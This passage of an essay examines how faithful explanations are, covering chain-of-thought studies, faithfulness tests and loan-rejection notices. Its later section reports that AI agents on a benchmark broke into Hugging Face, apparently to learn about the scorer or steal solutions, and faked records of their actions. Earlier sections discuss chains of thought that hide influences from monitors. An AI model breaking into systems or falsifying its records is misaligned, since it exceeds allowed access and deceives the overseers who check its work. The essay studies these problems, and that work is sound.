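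Models sometimes ignore their own mistakes without any such interference. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct length of 13 to calculate the perimeter. We can tell from the text alone that the written 16 can't have led to the answer.

Even a correct chain of reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes chains that match the correct steps from chains whose later steps depend on the earlier ones. Suppose two models both simplify 3 + 4 + 5 to 7 + 5 and then answer 12. If we change the middle step to 9 + 5, a model that uses that step will answer 14, while one that works directly from the question will still answer 12.

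Some recent definitions of faithfulness require that the question affect the answer only through the chain of thought. *CASE* (2026) uses this definition, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly requires influence to pass from the prompt to the chain and from the chain to the answer. In mediation analysis terms, the question should have an indirect effect through the chain and no direct effect.

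Requiring a model to decide from its written reasoning alone is stronger than requiring it to use that reasoning, since a model could use both the question and the reasoning. But the stronger requirement doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones. A model that writes "the income is too low" for everyone from one postcode meets it as long as the model decides from that sentence alone.

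### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for a model's final answer in its activations before it began to write. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it went on to answer "no". They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and tested how well a new activation's position along it predicted the final answer.

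They measured this by the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For each model and task, they also took 50 correct answers and either replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis or rewrote it to support the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Questions | Prediction before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
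|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often decide before they reason. They also describe the models as highly robust to changes in the chain, but the results on the anachronism questions don't fit this description. The answers to those questions were almost perfectly predictable in advance, and removing the chain rarely changed them, yet a misleading chain changed them more than half the time. These models seem to have had two routes to the answer, only one of which used the text. On an ordinary run both routes would give the same answer, so we can't conclude from early prediction or from removing the chain that the text played no part in producing it.

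A pattern in a model's activations can predict an answer without affecting it, so Cox and colleagues also intervened by repeatedly pushing the activations along the direction for the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped more than half of the answers, many more than pushes of the same size in random directions did. Random pushes also flipped some answers, since a model that can no longer process a yes-or-no question will be wrong about half the time.

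Some of the steered models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which Cox and colleagues call non-entailment. One correctly reasoned that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, then accepted that it was the newest. Others invented a premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One was told that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament but wrote that Ada had finished above Mel.

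In the sports car case, the reasoning supported the opposite answer, so the push must have affected the answer by another route. In the golf case, the push may have worked through the written reasoning, by causing a false premise that then led to the false conclusion. An answer that a model is already likely to give before it reasons can therefore shape the reasoning, and that reasoning can still help produce the answer.

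Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the steered responses, and in a sample of 200 it put 108 in a third group, which had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. That looks more like general confusion than a plan to defend an answer. The researchers steered the model while it was writing its response, rather than at the point where they had predicted the answer. Their results show that this direction can change an answer, just as switching on B can turn on the backup network, but they are weaker evidence that the early state caused the answers on ordinary runs.

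The findings may not extend to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. Cox and colleagues tried one, GPT-OSS 20B, and its early activations predicted answers well only for anachronisms. Even there, steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do more of the necessary work in the text they write before answering, though the steering method may also not suit this model.

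*RFEval* (2026) proposes a test of whether a large reasoning model uses its stated reasoning and whether its output is consistent. Researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes position. To pass, the model must also produce coherent output both before and after the alteration. This test can detect the sports car case, where the conclusion contradicts the reasoning, but not a coherent pretext, because a model that follows its pretext will pass.

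### Whether the internal state caused the report

In the earlier example of 36 + 59, the attribution graph showed parallel paths to 95, but Claude 3.5 Haiku described the carrying method taught in school. Barez and colleagues cite this as a case where an explanation leaves out the shortcuts the model took.

The schoolbook explanation predicts very well what the model would do with other numbers. If we change 59 to 58, carrying gives 94, and the model will also give 94 if it adds correctly. So the explanation is faithful under the counterfactual standard if the specified changes are to the two numbers, but it is unfaithful under the history standard because no carrying appears in the graph.

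It is also evidence against introspection. The model probably described carrying because people describe addition that way in its training data, and it would have given the same explanation if its circuits had worked differently. The graph for the sum doesn't settle this, because it traces the causes of "95" and not of the later explanation. A model could also treat "how did you get that?" as a request for a method, as a teacher might.

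Researchers can test whether an internal state causes a report by creating the state themselves. Anthropic did this in its 2025 work on introspective awareness, which counts a report as introspective only if the state it describes caused it. The researchers recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. It almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when there was none.

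The comparison with and without the injection shows that the state affected the report. The model also sometimes reported the thought before it had written anything about the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the thought by reading its own output, as an observer might.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If they also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which is the right kind of cause for such a report. But when the model said it had meant the word, it still misdescribed how the word got there, because the researchers had inserted it.

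These experiments show that Claude can sometimes introspect on some injected concepts, but not that its explanations of its decisions usually come from the states that produced those decisions. Noticing a concept is much simpler than knowing why one chose an answer, and an injected pattern may be easier to notice than an ordinary one.

### Whether an explanation must mention every influence

Researchers disagree most about explanations that omit something that affected the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". When the model switches to the hinted answer, they count how often its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

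The results vary a lot between models and kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that in *Inference-Time-Compute*, a study by Chua and Evans, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. In other tests, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged an answer supplied in the prompt about 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that Chua and Evans used only hints that appeal to someone's opinion, on a single set of questions, so the 59% figure may not hold for other hints.

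In an essay, nostalgebraist argues that these tests demand too much, because an answer can depend on things outside the chain of thought even when the chain is accurate. A model may settle an easy question before writing the chain, in which case the chain and the answer are both reports of the same earlier reasoning. People also leave many influences out of their explanations, often because they don't know about them, and a complete list could be too long to give.

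*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds an account of why models omit hints. Text in a chain of thought usually serves a purpose, such as calculating an intermediate result, recalling a fact or checking an earlier step. Mentioning a hint rarely helps with any of these, so training does little to encourage it. On this view, a model that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily hiding anything.

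The same researchers suspect that a hint nudges many steps slightly instead of fixing the answer at the start. Suppose a model makes 21 separate choices about which facts to raise and how to read them, then gives the answer that most of the choices favour. If each choice is equally likely to favour or oppose the hinted answer, the model gives that answer half the time. If the hint raises each choice's chance of favouring that answer from 50% to 60%, the model gives it about 83% of the time, although no single step looks out of place.

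The researchers tested this on DeepSeek R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. They took chains of thought in which the model had adopted a wrong hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied the opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was mostly gradual.

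This is good evidence that the model used the text, because the copied text could influence its answer after the hint was removed. It doesn't show that the hint acted only through the text in the original run, when the model could still see the hint. The researchers also chose only chains that had ended in the hinted answer, so some increase was to be expected as more of each chain was copied. Still, the result counts against the idea that the answer was already fixed and none of the reasoning affected it.

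Barez and colleagues take the opposite side. They call a chain of thought causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. To be faithful, it must also follow sound reasoning and disclose all the relevant causal factors, though not every internal computation. One prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly tells the model not to leave out anything causally important.

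Requiring sound reasoning seems misplaced, since a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation. Requiring completeness is harder to dismiss, because an omitted influence may be what the reader needs to know. An employer who asks why GPT-3.5 preferred one nurse can already see the candidates' skills, but can't see that the model would probably have preferred the other candidate if their genders had been swapped. *Lie to Me* likewise describes work showing that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor when they omit key factors.

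Much of this disagreement is about what an explanation implies. "Candidate B has good problem-solving skills" may be true and may have contributed to the choice. But if the model gives it as the reason, the employer will naturally conclude that gender didn't matter, which is false under either standard. An omission is harmless when nobody would draw a false conclusion from it, as when a chain of thought for a sum doesn't mention which attention heads were active. Omitting gender isn't excusable just because its influence was small, since many small influences can add up to a large one.

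Defenders of chains of thought have a better reply when the worry is that a model might secretly plan something harmful. An unstated aim can nudge the reasoning only if the model recognises, within a single forward pass, that a sentence would serve that aim. Working out a complicated plan usually takes more steps than one forward pass allows, so the model would have to write some of them down. The argument is weaker if a model can disguise its reasoning as ordinary work, which these defenders accept is possible.

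Readers often cannot detect a nudge from the text. When other models were shown the hinted chains of thought, even leading ones that could easily answer the questions on their own often accepted the flawed reasoning. A simple word-frequency classifier could distinguish hinted from unhinted chains 65–75% of the time, partly because the hinted ones contained fewer words like "wait" and "maybe". Even a correct classification shows only that something probably influenced the chain. Finding out what it was requires changing the suspected factor and running the model again.

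## Which standard suits which purpose

An applicant who asks why a bank rejected her may want to know whether the bank treated her fairly, what to change before she applies again, or what happened to her application. An explanation that answers one of these questions well can answer the others poorly. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, makes the same point with the example of a stolen car. An engineer who asks about the theft wants to know how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief wants to know why he did it.

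Perhaps neither the history standard nor the dependence standard is right for every explanation. Shanklin and colleagues build on this idea to explain how to choose a test of faithfulness.

### What an explanation claims

Their argument starts from the idea that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy. We can't check whether an explanation is accurate until we know what it means, and many explanations of neural networks are ambiguous. Suppose a method highlights "income" and "debt" on a rejected loan application. This could mean that the rejection depended on these two features, or that they were enough for a rejection regardless of the others. If the method gives every feature an importance score instead, we could read the scores as predictions of how much the output would change, or only as a ranking.

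Jacovi and Goldberg had already called their definition of faithfulness incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no general definition can be complete, because the missing part depends on what people will use the explanation for. To show which choices a test involves, they write each test in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness = the assessments of all the comparisons, aggregated into one number

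- The comparisons are the changed inputs on which we run the model, such as the same application without the income figure.
- The assessment is a rule for scoring how the model responds to each changed input.
- The aggregation is the way we combine these scores, usually by averaging them.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form, including the three below. "Support" is the model's score for its original output, such as the probability it gave to "reject".

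| Test | Comparison | Assessment | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Input with random changes | Squared gap between the predicted and actual change in support | Low |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Drop in support | Low |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Drop in support | High |

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. This is another case of overdetermination. If support is 1 when the lender approves and 0 when it doesn't, the results are:

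| Explanation of the approval | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "She has a job" | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| "She has a job and a guarantor" | 0 (best) | 1 (best) |

The explanation "She has a job" completely passes the sufficiency test and completely fails the comprehensiveness test. Both results are correct, because the job was enough for approval but the approval didn't depend on it. If the lender had required both a job and a guarantor, the same explanation would have failed the sufficiency test and passed the comprehensiveness test.

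Infidelity depends on which changes we make. If we remove one feature at a time, the lender still approves, so the best importance scores for the job and the guarantor are both 0. If we always remove both, support falls by 1, and any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features, all present, and a support of 20. Each explanation consists of four importance scores, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use only the two features with the highest scores.

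| Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test favours a different explanation. The model isn't a strange one either, because removing a feature never increases its support.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight tests judge an explanation by comparing the model's output on the actual input with its output on changed inputs. The tests therefore use the same standard of accuracy and differ only in which claim they check. This is the researchers' reply to anyone who might object that the tests measure different things under the same name, or that some of them are inaccurate.

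This agreement partly results from how Shanklin and colleagues define the functional, which admits tests that use the model's outputs on actual and changed inputs but excludes tests that intervene on the model itself. They also accept that someone could require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and that this would be a disagreement about accuracy itself. So they have shown that there are many ways to specify the dependence standard, but not that the history standard is one of them.

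Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. One program checks for a job first and checks for a guarantor only if she has no job. Another checks for both before deciding. "She has a job" fully explains what led the first program to approve her, but it omits half of what led the second to do so. The two programs make the same decision on every input, so no test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

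Their more general argument still applies to the history standard. If an explanation claims that a certain process took place, we need a test that can detect that process. Whether we need to make such a claim depends on what the explanation is for.

### Giving the reasons for a refused loan

A creditor in the United States that refuses someone a loan must tell them the principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this rule is meant to discourage discrimination by making creditors explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their finances or correct errors in their records.

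The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But it must not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

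This part of the rule resembles the history standard. Suppose a creditor scores each application automatically, and staff review only those that pass. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons in the notice must come from the factors scored there. The reviewer might have rejected her anyway because of a gap in her employment that the scoring system ignores, but the notice can't mention the gap, because nobody considered it. The reviewer is like component B in the backup network. If we improved her score and let the reviewer respond, she would still be rejected, so an ordinary test of dependence would miss the factors the notice has to give.

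A scoring system may use dozens of factors, though, and the creditor has to decide which were the principal ones. The CFPB accepts various methods, such as picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The creditor therefore compares the applicant with others to choose which factors to list on the notice, but may choose only from those that played a part in the actual decision.

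Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing these reasons that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Divide the difference between the two profiles' scores among the factors, averaging over every possible order as Lee and colleagues do.
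4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Among notices of the same length, the procedure always picks the one that scores highest on a particular version of the faithfulness functional. The bank's researchers have therefore chosen a test of faithfulness, knowingly or not, and we can ask whether the legal setting supports their choice.

Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and applicants want to know how they fell short of qualifying. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for every feature. An applicant compared with that profile would learn how she differs from a very good customer, which might not be why the bank refused her.

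The setting gives less guidance about factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Reduction from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
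| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the 4 points equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries instead. But correcting either of the interacting factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If the figure for her use of credit was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

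We could rank the factors by the last column instead, but two factors that are each enough to cause a penalty would then get no credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases. They say that anyone who uses the bank's procedure must justify prioritizing each factor's share of the total over what the applicant could usefully correct. We could also name interacting factors as a pair and state whether correcting one would be enough.

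### Advice on changing a decision

The dependence standard suits someone who only wants to know how to get the loan next time, and who has little use for the causal history of the rejection. Taylor argues that explanations can protect people's autonomy by identifying factors that made a difference to a decision, since people can then try to change the result. If an applicant is advised to pay off £5,000 of debt, she needs it to be true that the bank would then approve her, but it doesn't matter to her which part of the model responds to debt.

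Researchers call advice of this kind algorithmic recourse. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn against treating it as the best kind of explanation. They imagine that a model rejects a 65-year-old's application for a loan, mainly because of her age. Two statements are true:

- She would have got the loan if she had been five to ten years younger.
- She would have got the loan if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more.

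Only the statement about debt and income describes something she can change, so a bank that aims to provide recourse will choose it. That statement is faithful under the dependence standard, but it leaves out the feature that counted most. If the bank told her that her age counted most, she couldn't change it, but she might be able to challenge the decision. Taylor makes a similar point about someone whose insurer turns them down because of an existing medical condition. They can't change the condition, but if they know it was the reason, they can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

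Even as advice, the statement about debt may be unreliable. She will be older by the time she has paid off $50,000, and if the model gives lower scores to people close to retirement, the same changes may no longer be enough. Like the bank in Beckers's example, this bank should say what it is holding fixed, including her age.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse can shift responsibility onto the wrong person. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains instead. The tenants could do this in their next flat, but it would be an absurd explanation of the fire.

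Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry mainly about explanation hacking. A complicated model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, so whoever explains the decision can search for one they like. A company could pick counterfactuals that hide bias, or give different people conflicting explanations. They compare this with p-hacking, in which scientists keep changing their variables or the amount of data they collect until a result looks statistically significant.

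The comparison with p-hacking is helpful but imperfect, because a hacked counterfactual can be true of the model, while a p-hacked finding may well be false. The counterfactual misleads people because they take it to be the main reason for the decision. The bank could prevent that mistake by presenting the statement about debt as advice, but the applicant would still not learn what role her age played.

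Explanation hacking seems possible with other methods too, although Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest it is peculiar to counterfactual ones. Méloux and colleagues found many interpretations of one tiny network, and someone with a motive could search them for one that suits them.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh prefer explanations that help people understand the decision, which means identifying the core factors it depended on. They leave open how to separate core factors from peripheral ones. In the loan example they stipulate that age counted most, but as the bank's procedure showed, different ways of measuring importance can produce different rankings. Their proposal gives a good reason not to offer advice alone, but it still requires choosing a test.

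### Finding out why something happened

An investigator who wants to know why a particular event occurred seems to need the history standard. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which required them to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

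Part of the evidence for this is what the agents already knew. They had worked out how to calculate the hidden data without using the weakness, so they had little need to steal it. But they believed a scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the data improperly. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but a false belief can still explain behavior. Many had also concluded that their tasks were impossible, which gave them less reason to look for a genuine solution.

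The other evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought. METR used its own AI agents to read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and label each one's apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
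| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Instructions from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two labels. The table therefore shows which reasons the agents had, but not which they acted on, the distinction Davidson drew. METR's AI agents also tried to pick each agent's primary motive. They chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%, but METR notes that the two were often hard to tell apart. Some agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

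These labels are weak evidence. METR's staff didn't have time to check them carefully. The model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. The labels also rely on what the agents wrote, and tests have shown that a model's chain of thought may not give the real reasons for its actions. However, the agents probably didn't write their reasoning to deceive a reader. They worked hard to fake the records of their actions, but METR saw no sign that they wanted to alter their chains of thought.

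METR could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. So METR could not rerun most of the agents under changed conditions, for example after telling them that nobody would check how they had obtained the data. METR's evidence for the motive comes from records of what the agents knew, wrote and did.

Such reruns would have been useful but might not have settled the question. If the agents no longer attacked Hugging Face once they stopped worrying about the scorer, that would support METR's account. If they still attacked, METR's account could still be right, because the wish for solutions might have taken over, as B takes over from A in the backup network. Agents also choose their words partly at random and influence one another, so no rerun would repeat the original events exactly. Reruns would mainly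 show how often attacks occur under given conditions.

To prevent another attack, a company needs to know what the earlier ones depended on. METR thinks the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. If so, removing those tasks might make attacks much rarer, and researchers could test this without knowing what each agent was thinking in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask what motives drove the misbehaviour and how those motives arose from the way the agents were trained and used. To answer both questions, an investigator has to describe what happened and establish what it depended on.

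### Choosing the test in advance

If the right test depends on an explanation's purpose, the people who provide explanations may be able to choose whichever test makes their explanations look best. Suppose a bank rejects anyone who has a low income or lives in a certain postcode, and an applicant falls into both groups. The bank tells her that it rejected her because of her income and doesn't mention her postcode. It correctly reports that this explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency, since her income alone was enough for a rejection. But the bank would still have rejected her if her income had been higher, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness, which the bank doesn't report.

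However, an explanation's purpose does not determine whether its claims are true. Whatever this bank's purpose, "your income was enough for us to reject you" is true and "we would have approved you if you had earned more" is false. The bank can make its choice without being challenged because "we rejected you because of your income" could mean either. Providers should therefore have to state exactly what they are claiming and how they tested it.

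Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting and justifying the choice of comparisons, assessment and aggregation. An auditor could then ask why a notice meant to discourage discrimination claims only that income was sufficient. But if the bank writes this report after seeing the results, it can try several tests and mention only the one it passed.

To prevent this, the bank would have to declare the claim and the test before generating any explanations, just as scientists can preregister an analysis to guard against p-hacking. The functional already includes a limited safeguard, because a test may not choose its comparisons based on the model's responses to them. This stops the bank from picking only the changed applications that make an explanation look good, but the bank can still pick a lenient test.

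A bank that knows its model well can predict which test it will pass, so declaring the test in advance is not enough. It would be safer for someone else to choose the test. The CFPB already makes part of this choice by requiring reasons from the stage that the applicant failed and by forbidding creditors to omit a principal reason. When the explanation is meant as advice, the applicant could say which changes she is willing to make and ask the bank to test those.

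Investigators can't declare a test before an event they didn't expect, but they can decide, before reading the records, what evidence would favour one motive over another. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions at the start, including one about the agents' reasoning, but a question doesn't specify what evidence would answer it. An investigator could decide in advance, for example, that attacks by agents who already had the hidden data would count against the theory that the agents wanted to steal it.
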